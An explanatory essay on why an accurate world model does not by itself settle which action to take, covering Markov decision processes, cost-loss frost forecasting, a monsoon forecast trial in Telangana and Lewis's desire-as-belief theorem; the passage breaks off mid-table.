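# Why an accurate model of the world does not by itself say which action to take

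## What a world model states and what a choice requires

In decision theory, control engineering and artificial intelligence, a world model is a function that gives the probabilities of what happens next for each state of an environment and each action available to an agent in that state. Examples include a model of how a reservoir's level responds to each release of water and a robot's learned predictor of where its arm will end up after each motor command. An agent can use such a function to work out the consequences of any action it might take, but even a perfect model does not by itself determine which one the agent should choose. The reasons come from decision theory and game theory, and several are decades older than the current interest in world models.

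Usage of the term is loose. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to learned simulators, to video generators, and to models that predict observations and actions together. The narrower meaning comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as any approximation, within a bounded error, of the environment's transition function:

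P(s′ | s, a)

The transition function gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. A perfect world model is this function.

### No ranking in the transition function

The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and an action. It doesn't measure how good any state is, and no such measure can be derived from it. Suppose actions a and b lead to different probabilities over the next state. Then some state x is more likely after a and, since each set of probabilities sums to 1, some other state y is more likely after b. An agent that cares only about reaching x should take a, and one that cares only about reaching y should take b. So whenever two actions differ in their immediate consequences, the model is compatible with preferring either.

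Richens and colleagues describe the environment as a "controlled Markov process", which is a decision problem without a reward function or a discount factor. They observe that an accurate model can yield good policies for any well-defined objective. This generality makes a world model very useful, but it is also why the model cannot supply the objective. The same model serves a robot that should deliver the coffee and a robot that should spill it. In Zhu's notation, the task likewise appears in the reward and the policy but not in the dynamics, because Zhu assumes that once the action is fixed, the environment responds in the same way whatever the task.

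Some textbooks use a single function that gives the joint probability of the next state and reward. Keeping transitions and rewards separate makes it easier to see what each contributes.

### Rewards, discounting and policies

A Markov decision process adds two things to the states, actions and transition function: a reward function R(s, a), which gives a number for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) separately lists the horizon, meaning the number of steps that count, and the optimality criterion. An agent might maximise its total reward, its discounted total or its average reward per step, and these can favour different behaviour in the same environment.

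Discounting means that a reward k steps away counts for γ^k times its face value, so the agent maximises the expected value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Boutilier and colleagues give several justifications for discounting later rewards. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the process never ends. An agent may also be able to invest a reward that it receives early, or the process may break down, as a robot might, with probability 1 − γ at each step, where γ is the discount factor. A complete world model would already include the chance of a breakdown, because that is a fact about the environment. A discount factor that expresses how much the agent cares about later rewards is not a fact about the environment, and the discussion below uses the term in this sense.

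A policy, written π(a | s), is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every situation the agent may be in. In the simplest setting a situation is just a state. The value function of a policy, V_π(s), is the expected discounted reward from state s onward for an agent that follows π. The optimal value function V∗(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves from s, and it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman:

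V∗(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The value of a state under the best behaviour equals the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the states to which that action may lead. The quantity in square brackets is the optimal value of action a in state s, usually written Q∗(s, a). The world model provides only P. The rewards, the discount factor and the instruction to maximise come from elsewhere. Planning means computing an action or a policy from all of these together.

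Expected utility is the more general idea behind this. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ Pₐ(o) U(o)

Here U(o) measures how good outcome o is for the agent, and Pₐ(o) is the probability of o if the agent takes action a. In a Markov decision process, the outcome is a whole history of states and actions, and its utility is the discounted sum of the rewards received.

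The utilities must reflect how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is preferred. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Suppose being dry but encumbered has utility 5, getting wet 0, and being dry and unencumbered 10. Taking the umbrella is then worth 5 and leaving it 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the forecast and the order of the outcomes are the same, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. The better choice changes because getting wet is now less bad compared with the nuisance of carrying an umbrella. A walker with an accurate forecast and a clear ranking of the three outcomes therefore still needs to know how large the differences between them are.

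### A worked example

An agent in state A can take a reward of 3 and stop, or take 0 and move to state B, where it collects 10 one step later. Every transition is certain. Stopping is worth 3, and moving to B is worth 10γ, where γ is the discount factor.

| Discount factor | Value of stopping | Value of waiting | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 9 | Wait |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 | Either |
| 0.2 | 3 | 2 | Stop |

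The transition function is the same in every row. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 should wait and an agent with 0.2 should stop, and neither could correct the other by citing a fact about A or B. Different rewards can also change which action is right. If both agents have a discount factor of 0.9 but one values the prize at B at only 3, waiting is worth 2.7 to that agent, so it should stop.

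Accuracy still matters. Suppose the agent with discount factor 0.9 wrongly believes that waiting leads to B only a quarter of the time, and otherwise to nothing. It values waiting at 2.25, less than the 3 it gets by stopping, so it stops. Its regret, the value lost compared with the best available choice, is 9 − 3 = 6. A better model would help here, because the agent waits if it gives B a probability above one third.

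The horizon, or number of steps left, can also reverse a choice even when the transition probabilities and rewards stay the same, as Boutilier and colleagues show with an office robot. Mail is waiting and someone has asked for coffee. Fetching either item and delivering the mail always succeed, but each attempt to deliver coffee succeeds with probability 0.3. The robot earns 3 in each state with no outstanding coffee request and 1 in each state with no waiting mail. With two steps left, it should fetch the mail, because a certain reward of 1 is better than an expected reward of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. With three steps left, it should fetch the coffee, which is now worth 2.43 against 2 for the mail because there is time for a second delivery attempt.

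### The claim

Two agents with the same correct model of the world can rightly act differently, and an agent with a correct model can still not know which action is best for it.

The first part follows from the A/B example. The second applies even to an agent whose rewards and discount factor are settled. In a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, the model, rewards and discount factor together determine which policies are optimal, but an agent may be unable to work out which policies those are. Both parts are consistent with the model being useful, and usually necessary, for choosing well.

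An agent with a correct model may still lack any of four things it needs to make a choice. It may lack utilities, so it knows what each action would lead to but not which result is better, or by how much. It may lack the computation needed to find the best of the actions that its model and utilities let it compare. It may lack a decision rule, since agents with the same utilities and credences (the probabilities they assign to propositions) can choose differently if one follows causal decision theory and the other follows evidential decision theory. Or it may not have settled whether to optimise the single move or the whole policy, which can lead to different actions in some problems.

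Decision theory supports separating utilities from the decision rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) divides expected utility theory into a utility function, a probability function and an "aggregation norm" that combines them. Philosophers have challenged each part separately. Someone who accepts all the probabilities and utilities can still refuse to rank actions by their probability-weighted average utility, for instance because of an aversion to risk.

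An accurate model is nearly enough to settle some choices. This can happen when one action gives the better outcome on every ranking that anyone actually holds. A hiker who must choose between two footbridges of equal length, and who knows that one of them will collapse, needs no theory of value. Decision theorists have a related notion, state-wise dominance, for an option that is better in every possible state of the world. But dominance presupposes a ranking of outcomes, which the model does not supply, and the hiker's choice is easy only because people rank the outcomes the same way.

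The problem must also be small. Boutilier and colleagues report that an agent that always sees the full state can find an optimal policy in time that grows polynomially with the number of states. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features that describe them. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 states, and thirty give more than a billion. If the agent sees only part of the state, finding the best policy over an unlimited horizon is undecidable, which means no algorithm can solve every instance.

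### The principle of optimality

In a large and important class of problems, it does not matter whether an agent chooses moves or policies. Bellman (1954) gave the reason in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*. He called a policy optimal if it is "most advantageous according to some preassigned criterion", so for him too the criterion came from outside the description of the system. The classical way to find such a policy was to list every feasible one, compute the return of each and pick the one with the largest return. With two choices at each of fifty stages, there are about 10¹⁵ sequences to compare. Bellman pointed out that this method demands far too much information, because an agent needs only a rule for what to do now, given its current state, rather than the complete sequence in advance.

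Bellman's principle of optimality makes this possible. Whatever the first state and decision were, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state that results. If a policy starting at A reaches B and then continues in a way that could be improved, replacing that continuation with a better one would raise the value from B without changing anything before B. The value from A would then rise too, so the original policy could not have been optimal from A.

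The agent can therefore build an optimal policy one state at a time, by taking the action with the highest optimal value Q∗(s, a) at each state.

They agree only if the agent scores the move by its full value, including later rewards, because stopping at A has the higher immediate reward. Bellman's example of two gold mines shows the same problem. A single machine can work either mine, and each use either extracts a fixed fraction of the gold there or destroys the machine. Suppose the next use in the first mine has an expected yield of 18 units and a 10 per cent risk of destroying the machine, while the next use in the second has an expected yield of 36 units and a 40 per cent risk. The second mine yields twice as much now. Bellman's solution is to divide the expected gain by the risk of loss, which favours the first mine, 18/0.1 = 180 against 36/0.4 = 90. Over two uses, the first mine followed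 by the second yields an expected 18 + 0.9 × 36 = 50.4 units, while the reverse order yields 36 + 0.6 × 18 = 46.8. Bellman added that this ratio fails in more complicated processes, although the principle behind it still holds.

The optimal value of an action also assumes that the agent will choose well afterwards. Waiting at A is worth 9 only if the agent goes on to collect the 10 at B. If it will predictably leave B with nothing, waiting is worth 0 and it should take the 3.

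The replacement argument requires three conditions. First, the agent must be able to tell that it is at B, or it cannot attach a separate action to B. Second, the environment must stay fixed, so that changing what the agent would do at B leaves the probabilities everywhere else unchanged. This fails if other people foresee the agent's policy and respond to it. Third, value must add up step by step. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a rule that mail should never wait longer than ten minutes, which a reward that depends only on the mail's location cannot express. The usual fix is to add the waiting time to the state, which restores the principle but makes the problem larger.

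## A frost forecast used by three growers

A grower deciding whether to protect an orchard from frost tonight doesn't need to plan ahead, because the decision won't affect the weather or tomorrow's options. The grower needs only the probability of frost and a view of how bad frost damage would be compared with the expense of protection. Even so, growers with the same forecast can rightly make different decisions.

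Meteorologists call this the cost-loss problem. Roulston and Smith apply it to the villagers in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, and cite work on it going back to Ångström in 1922.

### When to protect

Protection costs C on every night the grower uses it, with or without frost. Frost on an unprotected night costs L. In this model, protection always works and C is less than L.

| | Frost | No frost |
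|---|---|---|
| Protect | C | C |
| Do not protect | L | 0 |

Let p be the probability of frost. Protecting costs C for certain, while not protecting has an expected cost of p × L + (1 − p) × 0 = pL. Protecting is therefore cheaper on average when

pL > C, or equivalently p > C/L

If the two sides are equal, both choices are equally good. This comparison is the expected-utility rule with costs in place of utilities. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, credits the cost-loss model to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977) and notes that the ratio C/L is enough to characterise a user's decision problem. The forecast gives p but not C/L, so a forecaster who wants to tell people when to protect their crops has to assume a value for the ratio.

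### One hundred nights

Suppose three growers farm in the same valley. Over 100 nights there are 20 frosts, and each frost costs a grower 20 if the trees are unprotected. Protecting the trees for a night costs the low-cost grower 1, the middle-cost grower 5 and the high-cost grower 14. They should protect their trees when the probability of frost is above 5, 25 and 70 per cent respectively.

Without a forecast, the growers know only that one night in five brings frost, so they treat every night alike. Never protecting costs 20 × 20 = 400. Always protecting costs 100, 500 or 1,400, depending on the grower. The low-cost grower therefore always protects and pays 100, while the other two never protect and lose 400 each.

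Now they receive a forecast that gives a 60 per cent chance of frost on 20 of the nights and 10 per cent on the other 80. It is calibrated, meaning that frost comes as often as forecast, on 12 of the 60 per cent nights and 8 of the 10 per cent nights. The forecast saves nothing for the low-cost grower, who still protects every night because even 10 per cent is above 5, or for the high-cost grower, who still never protects because 60 per cent is below 70. The middle-cost grower protects on the 20 nights with a 60 per cent chance, which costs 100, and loses 160 to the 8 frosts on the other nights, for a total of 260 instead of 400.

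All three believe the forecast. It is worthless to two of them because it never changes what they do.

A forecast that was always certain and always right would help everyone. All three growers would protect on exactly the 20 frosty nights, paying 20, 100 or 280 in total, because each prefers paying for a night's protection to losing 20. But a perfect world model gives the true probabilities, which need not be 0 or 1. If frost is a matter of chance on those 20 nights, 60 per cent is the correct forecast, and the growers will still disagree about what to do.

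So far the growers differ in their costs, which are facts about their farms. Differences in values can also change when a grower should protect the crop, as they changed the decision for the walker with the umbrella. If a middle-cost grower with no savings regards losing 20 as twelve times as bad as paying 5 for protection, the threshold falls from 25 per cent to 1/12, or about 8 per cent, and this grower also protects on nights with a 10 per cent chance of frost. This example does not settle whether a complete model could contain such a weighting.

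*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from India. Early rain sometimes gives way to a dry spell that kills young crops. A farmer who lives off the harvest may decide that a 30 per cent chance of such a false start is too risky to plant, while one with a secure income outside farming may go ahead. The forecaster doesn't know either farmer's circumstances, so can't prescribe the best action for each.

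### Accuracy and value

Suppose another forecast gives the same growers a 25 per cent chance of frost on 80 nights and 0 per cent on 20. It is calibrated too, since frost comes on 20 of the 80 nights and on none of the others. Meteorologists often measure the accuracy of such forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 if frost comes and 0 if it doesn't:

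Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. For the two forecasts the sums are:

- 60/10 forecast: (12 × 0.4² + 8 × 0.6² + 8 × 0.9² + 72 × 0.1²) / 100 = 0.12
- 25/0 forecast: (20 × 0.75² + 60 × 0.25² + 20 × 0²) / 100 = 0.15

Saying 20 per cent every night would score 0.16, so the 25/0 forecast scores only slightly better than no forecast. The low-cost grower should still choose it, because it identifies 20 nights when protection is unnecessary and so cuts the bill from 100 to 80. The middle-cost grower, whose threshold is exactly 25 per cent, saves nothing, because the other 80 nights cost 400 with or without protection.

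| Grower | No forecast | 60/10 forecast | 25/0 forecast | Certain forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost (C = 1) | 100 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Middle-cost (C = 5) | 400 | 260 | 400 | 100 |
| High-cost (C = 14) | 400 | 400 | 400 | 280 |

Murphy and Ehrendorfer (1987) showed in *On the relationship between the accuracy and value of forecasts in the cost-loss ratio situation* that forecasts with the same Brier score can differ in value to a user, so a forecast can become more accurate and less valuable at the same time. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguished a forecast's quality, or how well it matches observations, from its value, or the benefit people get from using it. Researchers have since found a similar divergence between accuracy and value in models that AI agents learn for planning.

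The Brier score does track a forecast's value averaged over enough different users. Suppose many growers have protection costs spread evenly between 0 and 20. Over the 100 nights, the 60/10 forecast saves them 40 each on average and the 25/0 forecast saves them 10. These savings are proportional to the forecasts' improvements on the 0.16 score, 0.04 and 0.01. *Decisions decisions*, which compares forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), credits Murphy (1966) with the general result about averaging over all cost-loss ratios.

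But the even spread is a doubtful assumption about the users. According to *GenCast*, the ratios for severe weather are typically small, roughly 0.01 to 0.2. In the frost example, the 25/0 forecast is better for everyone with a ratio below about 0.13, which covers most of that range, even though its score is worse.

A forecast is usually most valuable to someone for whom always acting and never acting would otherwise cost the same. According to CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, relative value is highest when the cost-loss ratio equals the event's normal frequency. In the valley, this is a grower with C = 4, whose costs would total 400 under either policy. The 60/10 forecast saves this grower 160.

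Replacing the probabilities with a plain yes or no can leave some growers worse off. Suppose the forecaster announces "frost" on the 60 per cent nights and "no frost" on the others, and the growers protect their crops only when frost is announced. The low-cost grower stops protecting on 80 nights, suffers 8 frosts and pays 180 instead of 100. The high-cost grower protects on 20 nights and pays 440 instead of 400. Only the middle-cost grower does as well as before, because the forecaster's cut-off happens to suit that grower.

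Real forecasts show the same pattern. *Decisions decisions* reports that a single high-resolution forecast had no value for users with high or low cost-loss ratios, while an ensemble, which runs the model many times to estimate probabilities, had more value at every ratio. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that, for unusually low temperatures one day ahead, an AI system's single forecast had value for ratios from 0.05 to 0.71 and its ensemble for ratios from 0.01 to 0.89.

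The general theorem behind this is due to the statistician David Blackwell. Aitken and colleagues use it to prove that calibrated probabilities leave every user at least as well off, in expectation, as a yes-or-no message made from them, whatever the user values. The theorem does not rank the 60/10 and 25/0 forecasts, because neither is a blurred version of the other, so choosing between them requires knowing whom the forecast is for.

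These calculations all assume that users know how reliable the forecast is. *What is the true value of forecasts?* models users who have to learn this from experience and finds that they gain less than the standard calculation predicts. The shortfall is largest when users have intermediate cost-loss ratios and the forecast is moderately skilful.

### The Telangana trial

Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, tested how farmers in Telangana, a state in southern India, respond to a forecast. Farmers there must decide what to plant and on how much land before they know when the monsoon will begin. An early start means a longer season and better returns, especially on cash crops such as cotton.

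The researchers randomly assigned 250 villages to three groups. In 100 villages they offered farmers a forecast of the monsoon's arrival, in 50 they offered insurance against a late monsoon, and the other 100 served as controls. The sample was about 1,240 households, and the researchers left out heavily irrigated villages, where the timing of the rain matters less. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research issued the forecast roughly 40 days before the monsoon. The forecast had been right in each of the previous ten years, and when the researchers checked it against records from 1965 to 2015, it was right in 73 per cent of years.

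Before offering the forecast, interviewers asked each farmer to distribute ten beans over the roughly two-week periods in which the monsoon might arrive. This gave them a rough probability distribution for each farmer. Some farmers expected the rain up to four weeks earlier than others. In the control group, those who expected it later invested less.

The 2022 forecast correctly predicted an average monsoon starting between 11 and 19 June. Afterwards, the beliefs of farmers in the forecast villages were 26 per cent closer to the actual date than those of farmers in the control villages. What the forecast farmers did next depended on what they had expected before. Burlig and colleagues divided them into thirds by their prior beliefs and compared each third with control farmers who had similar beliefs.

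| Expected monsoon | Change in land cultivated | Change in spending on inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Early | −22% | −9% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Average | No clear change | No clear change |
| Late | +21% | +31% |

Farmers who had expected late rain were also 17 percentage points more likely to grow a cash crop. The increase in their land was only marginally significant by itself, but the difference between the early and late groups was clear for both land and spending. The researchers had planned to use two groups but switched to three because about 40 per cent of farmers already expected the rain within the forecast dates. An analysis that used prior beliefs as a continuous measure gave similar results.

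Profits followed investment less closely. Floods in July damaged many crops, and farmers who had expanded had more at risk. Food consumption per person still rose by 7 per cent in the forecast group as a whole.

The trial is good evidence that beliefs affect investment and that an accurate forecast can shift both, but it is much weaker evidence about values. A forecast of an average monsoon is bad news to a farmer who expected an early one and good news to a farmer who expected a late one, so two farmers with the same stakes and attitude to risk would change their plans in opposite directions. The three growers, by contrast, believe the same probability and still act differently.

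Values may still have contributed. The researchers assigned forecasts at random but could not assign prior beliefs, and farmers with more land tended to expect earlier rain. Some of the difference between the groups could come from wealth or caution associated with those beliefs.

The insurance villages come closer to testing how the stakes affect decisions. The policy paid up to about $190 if the monsoon came at least 30 days late. It had no detectable effect on when farmers expected the rain, but those who expected an early or average monsoon invested more once they had the insurance. So changing what farmers stood to lose changed their decisions, while their beliefs stayed about the same. But the insurance changed how much money farmers would receive, so the result doesn't show how differently two farmers value the same sum.

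### Forecasts for millions of farmers

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent weekly forecasts of the local monsoon onset to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. The forecasts combined two AI weather models with historical rainfall records. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) found that no model was consistently best across all regions and measures of error, so selecting the models involved a judgement about users. It notes that farmers without savings might be especially concerned about false alarms, which can lead them to plant too early.

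The designers also had to consider what farmers already knew. In one area at about 18 degrees north, past onset dates alone give a 9 per cent chance that the monsoon will begin in the week after 26 June. A farmer who has seen no monsoon rain by then should put the chance at 42 per cent. Aitken and colleagues found that the AI models alone did not reliably improve on such reasoning more than a week ahead, so they blended the two. In 2025, when the monsoon stalled for more than two weeks after an early start, the blend's Brier score was about 20 per cent better than that of a forecast based only on past dates.

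The benefit of the messages is less certain. IANS reported in *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods* that 31 to 52 per cent of farmers in telephone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar said they had adjusted their planting decisions. Such surveys cannot show how many would have changed their plans anyway.

Aitken and colleagues nevertheless argue that changed decisions are a better test of a forecast than one season's profits. A farmer told of an 80 per cent chance of flooding may sensibly pay for precautions and then see no flood. A cautious farmer may use a good forecast to reduce risk, accepting a lower average income in return. If the forecasts are calibrated and include what farmers already know, those who change a decision can expect to be better off by their own standards, and an evaluator can establish this without knowing those standards.

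The India Meteorological Department introduced its own weekly probabilistic forecasts in May 2026. They cover 16 states and more than 3,000 sub-districts, according to Business Today's *Now get AI-enabled weather forecast from IMD* (2026). Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers* reports that Telangana is turning the forecasts into advisories for farmers, with Development Innovation Lab India as the evaluation partner. To separate values from beliefs, an evaluation would have to compare farmers who expect the same weather but differ in whether they can afford a failed crop.

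## Whether a complete model could contain what is good

A grower with no savings may protect the orchard at a lower probability of frost than a richer neighbour would, because losing the crop matters more to the poorer grower. Someone could object that how much a loss matters is itself a fact. If there are facts about what is good, a complete model would include them, and it would then seem to settle what the grower should do.

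The objection assumes that there are facts about what is good and that an agent who knew them would want to act on them. Philosophers have not settled whether such facts exist. Decision theory helps more with the second assumption, which concerns how beliefs about goodness relate to desires.

### Hume on belief and motivation

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739, book 2, part 3, section 3), the philosopher David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up an account only because he wants to know what he owes. Reason, Hume wrote, "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He thought a preference is contrary to reason only when it rests on a mistake, such as a belief in something that does not exist or a wrong idea of how to get what one wants. Without such a mistake, even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger would not be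 contrary to reason. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, defends a modern version of this view, on which nobody acts without a desire.

Philosophers often explain the difference between beliefs and desires by their "direction of fit". Beliefs should change to fit the world, while desires lead people to change the world to fit them. A grower who believes the night is mild should give up that belief when she sees ice on the grass. But the ice gives her no reason to stop wanting the orchard free of frost, so she lights the heaters.

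Opponents of Hume reply that judging something good can be enough to move a person. The American philosopher David Lewis gave them an example. Your department must choose between a pleasant job candidate and an unpleasant one who is slightly better at philosophy. You would much rather have the pleasant one as a colleague, but you vote for the other because you believe that would be best. Your belief about what is good seems to have overruled your desire. Lewis, who sided with Hume, answered that you also had a "cold" desire, one without enthusiasm, to hire the best candidate.

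Examples like this are unlikely to settle the dispute, because a Humean can always describe the belief that moved someone as a cold desire. Lewis looked for a more exact test.

### Lewis's theorem

In "Desire as Belief" (1988) and a sequel in 1996, Lewis considered the thesis that a rational agent desires something exactly as much as the agent believes it would be good. Let D(A) be the desirability of a proposition A to the agent, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let A° (pronounced "A halo") be the proposition that A would be good. The thesis is

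D(A) = P(A°)

where P is the agent's credence. Lewis took this to hold for every proposition and every rational agent, both before and after the agent learns something new.

Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, sets out the argument step by step. Lewis used the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey, in which the desirability of A is the average desirability of the different ways A could be true, weighted by their probabilities given A. An agent who learns A rules out the cases in which A is false. Those cases were never part of the average, so D(A) stays the same. If D(A) equals P(A°) both before and after, then P(A°) must stay the same too:

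P(A° | A) = P(A°)

So A and A° must be probabilistically independent. They must also remain independent whatever the agent learns, and this is where the thesis fails.

Suppose a resident is 50% confident that the town will build a bypass and 50% confident that building it would be good, and treats the two claims as independent. A reliable councillor who knows whether each claim is true tells her only that at least one of them is.

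| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Built, and good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Built, and not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not built, but would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not built, and would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| **Credence that the bypass would be good** | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **The same credence, given that the town builds it** | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two propositions are no longer independent. Under the thesis, the bypass must now have a desirability of 2/3. But the councillor has ruled out only a case without a bypass, so the average over the cases with a bypass is still 1/2.

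Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that requiring desire and belief to match only roughly doesn't help. If both credences start at 0.1, the same news raises the credence that the bypass would be good to about 0.53, while the credence that it would be good given that the town builds it stays at 0.1. Lewis concluded that the thesis was false because he thought it more reasonable to give it up than to give up the standard rule for learning from evidence.

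### Goodness according to whom

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, proposed that desirability should equal the credence that A is good given that A is true:

D(A) = P(A° | A)

This version passes the test. The bypass has a desirability of 1/2 before and after the councillor speaks, and learning that the town will build it does not change that value.

Lewis replied in 1996 that Price's version amounts to D(A) = P(G | A), where G is the single proposition that something objectively good happens. According to Campbell's *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (2017), Lewis did not try to refute Price's version. He thought it was "not the right form of anti-Humeanism" because it implies that all rational agents ultimately want the same thing. He had meant to test a weaker view, on which desires depend on beliefs but equally well-informed people may still want different things.

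The view that Lewis set aside is the important one for the question about models. If it is true, two rational agents with the same complete model will rank every action the same way, and the objection largely succeeds.

Campbell argues that Price's version does not have this consequence, because G could be a different proposition for each agent. He also objects to the theorem itself. He argues that Lewis was wrong to treat A and A° as logically independent, because the original thesis implies that the credence in A° always equals the credence that something good happens given A. But then the credence in A° would have to match a conditional credence however the agent's beliefs change, and Lewis had argued in 1976 that no proposition can meet this requirement except in trivial cases. Campbell acknowledges the difficulty, but replies that the 1976 result is controversial and would in any case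 be a different argument against the thesis.

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but point out that it keeps A° fixed while the agent's credences change. They suggest that "good" may be indexical, like "here" or "I", so that what it refers to depends on the speaker and the speaker's state of mind. On a simple theory of this kind, "the bypass is good" means "I approve of the bypass". When the councillor's news changes the resident's attitudes, it may also change which proposition her sentence expresses, so her desire and belief can still match.

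Lewis thought this was too easy, since one can always find some proposition with the right credence. An old objection to theories of this kind is that if I report my approval and you report your disapproval, we haven't contradicted each other. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who expect to respond alike can treat a difference in approval as a sign that one of them has gone wrong.

Even if that answer works, an indexical "good" gives little support to the objection about complete models. A model could include the facts that the resident approves of the bypass and that her neighbour does not. It would then contain both of their utilities as facts about them, but they could still rightly vote differently.

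### What an agent can learn

Others question what Lewis assumed about learning. In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) describe each possible world by a pair of states, one for all the physical facts and one for all the facts about value. If the agent's credence in each pair is the product of the credences in its two parts, learning a purely physical fact never changes the agent's beliefs about value. The thesis then holds for physical propositions, even as the agent learns more of them. The councillor's message combines a claim about what the town will do with a claim about what would be good, so it is not a purely physical fact. Williams also doubts that every such combination can be coherently learned.

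The construction shows that desire and belief can match in some nontrivial cases. It is less convincing as an account of how people learn about value. If the resident hears that a friend whose moral judgement she trusts opposes the bypass, she has learned an ordinary fact about her friend, and she may reasonably become less confident that the bypass would be good. Bradley and List accept that physical facts and value can be correlated in an agent's beliefs. In such cases they would give up Lewis's premise that learning A leaves its desirability unchanged. In their example, a decathlete who is poor at sprinting and good at the high jump hopes that athletic ability depends mostly on jumping. If she learns that she will sprint well, she may hope for the opposite.

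*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2015) argues that the premise conflicts with Jeffrey's theory, where desirability measures how welcome news would be. News that you will survive the day is worth little if you were already almost certain of it. Jeffrey gave a fixed value, usually zero, to news that tells you nothing, so the desirability of A moves towards that value as A becomes certain. This objection depends on Jeffrey's choice of scale. Stefánsson and Bradley note that the ranking of complete possibilities need not change when the numbers do, and Lewis could reply that he was holding the values of those possibilities fixed.

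Their other objection to the thesis does not depend on the disputed premise. In their example, Ann and Bob have fallen overboard and will drown unless someone saves them. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and just as certain about saving Bob. You find saving both about twice as desirable as saving one. According to the thesis, your credence (how sure you are) that saving both would be good should then be close to 2, but a credence cannot exceed 1. You can be equally sure that two things are good even when one is much better than the other.

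Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, avoids this problem by using expected goodness:

D(A) = Σ g × P(the world is good to degree g | A)

This is the expected-utility formula with degrees of goodness as the utilities. Broome thinks both sides should accept it, though they disagree about what makes a world good to a given degree. A Humean thinks this ultimately depends on people's desires. The formula is compatible with either answer, so it cannot show whether the degrees of goodness belong in a model of the world. It may be somewhat vulnerable to Lewis's kind of argument too. *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* proves that Broome's principle and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases.

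### Facts that an agent could ignore

According to Lewis's theorem, the desirability of every proposition A cannot always equal an agent's credence in a fixed proposition that A is good. The theorem assumes that the agent may learn any proposition and that learning A never changes A's desirability. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that the two can still be equal for one person at one time. The theorem does not show that there are no facts about goodness, or that a rational agent would be indifferent to them.

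Suppose there are facts about what is good, and someone adds them to a world model. Each state then includes a number g for how good it is, along with the temperature, the level of the river and everything else. An agent could use this model to maximise g, to minimise g, or to ignore g and maximise the temperature. Like any other feature of the state, g affects the agent's choices only if the reward depends on it.

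An opponent of Hume can argue that an agent who knows what is good and ignores it is irrational. That may be right, and a Humean can accept it. Stefánsson and Bradley treat the desire-as-belief thesis as a requirement on rational agents that ordinary people often fail to meet, and they quote the Humean philosopher Michael Smith, who allows that rationality may require certain desires to accompany certain beliefs. On this view, a complete model could contain the correct answer to what an agent ought to want. The agent would still have to want it, and whether it does is a fact about how the agent chooses.

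A stronger view is that nobody can sincerely believe something is good without wanting it to some degree, so no believer could be indifferent to g. But this is a claim about minds that form beliefs, and gives no reason to expect the same of a planning program that stores g as one more number.

### Working backwards from choices

A model does not determine an agent's choices, and we cannot work back from those choices to a single model and set of values without a further assumption. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, and that only one set of credences fits those preferences if each prize is worth the same to the agent in every state of the world. *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, examines this assumption about prizes. Without it,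 the same choices fit many different pairs of credences and utilities.

Suppose a grower chooses among tickets that each pay x pounds if there is frost tonight and y pounds if there isn't. She always takes the ticket with the largest total, x + y. One explanation is that she thinks the chance of frost is 0.5 and values money equally either way. Another is that she thinks the chance is only 0.2 but values each pound four times as much after a frost, when she will have trees to replace.

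| | Credence in frost | Value of £1 after frost | Value of £1 without frost | Expected utility of a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5x + 0.5y |
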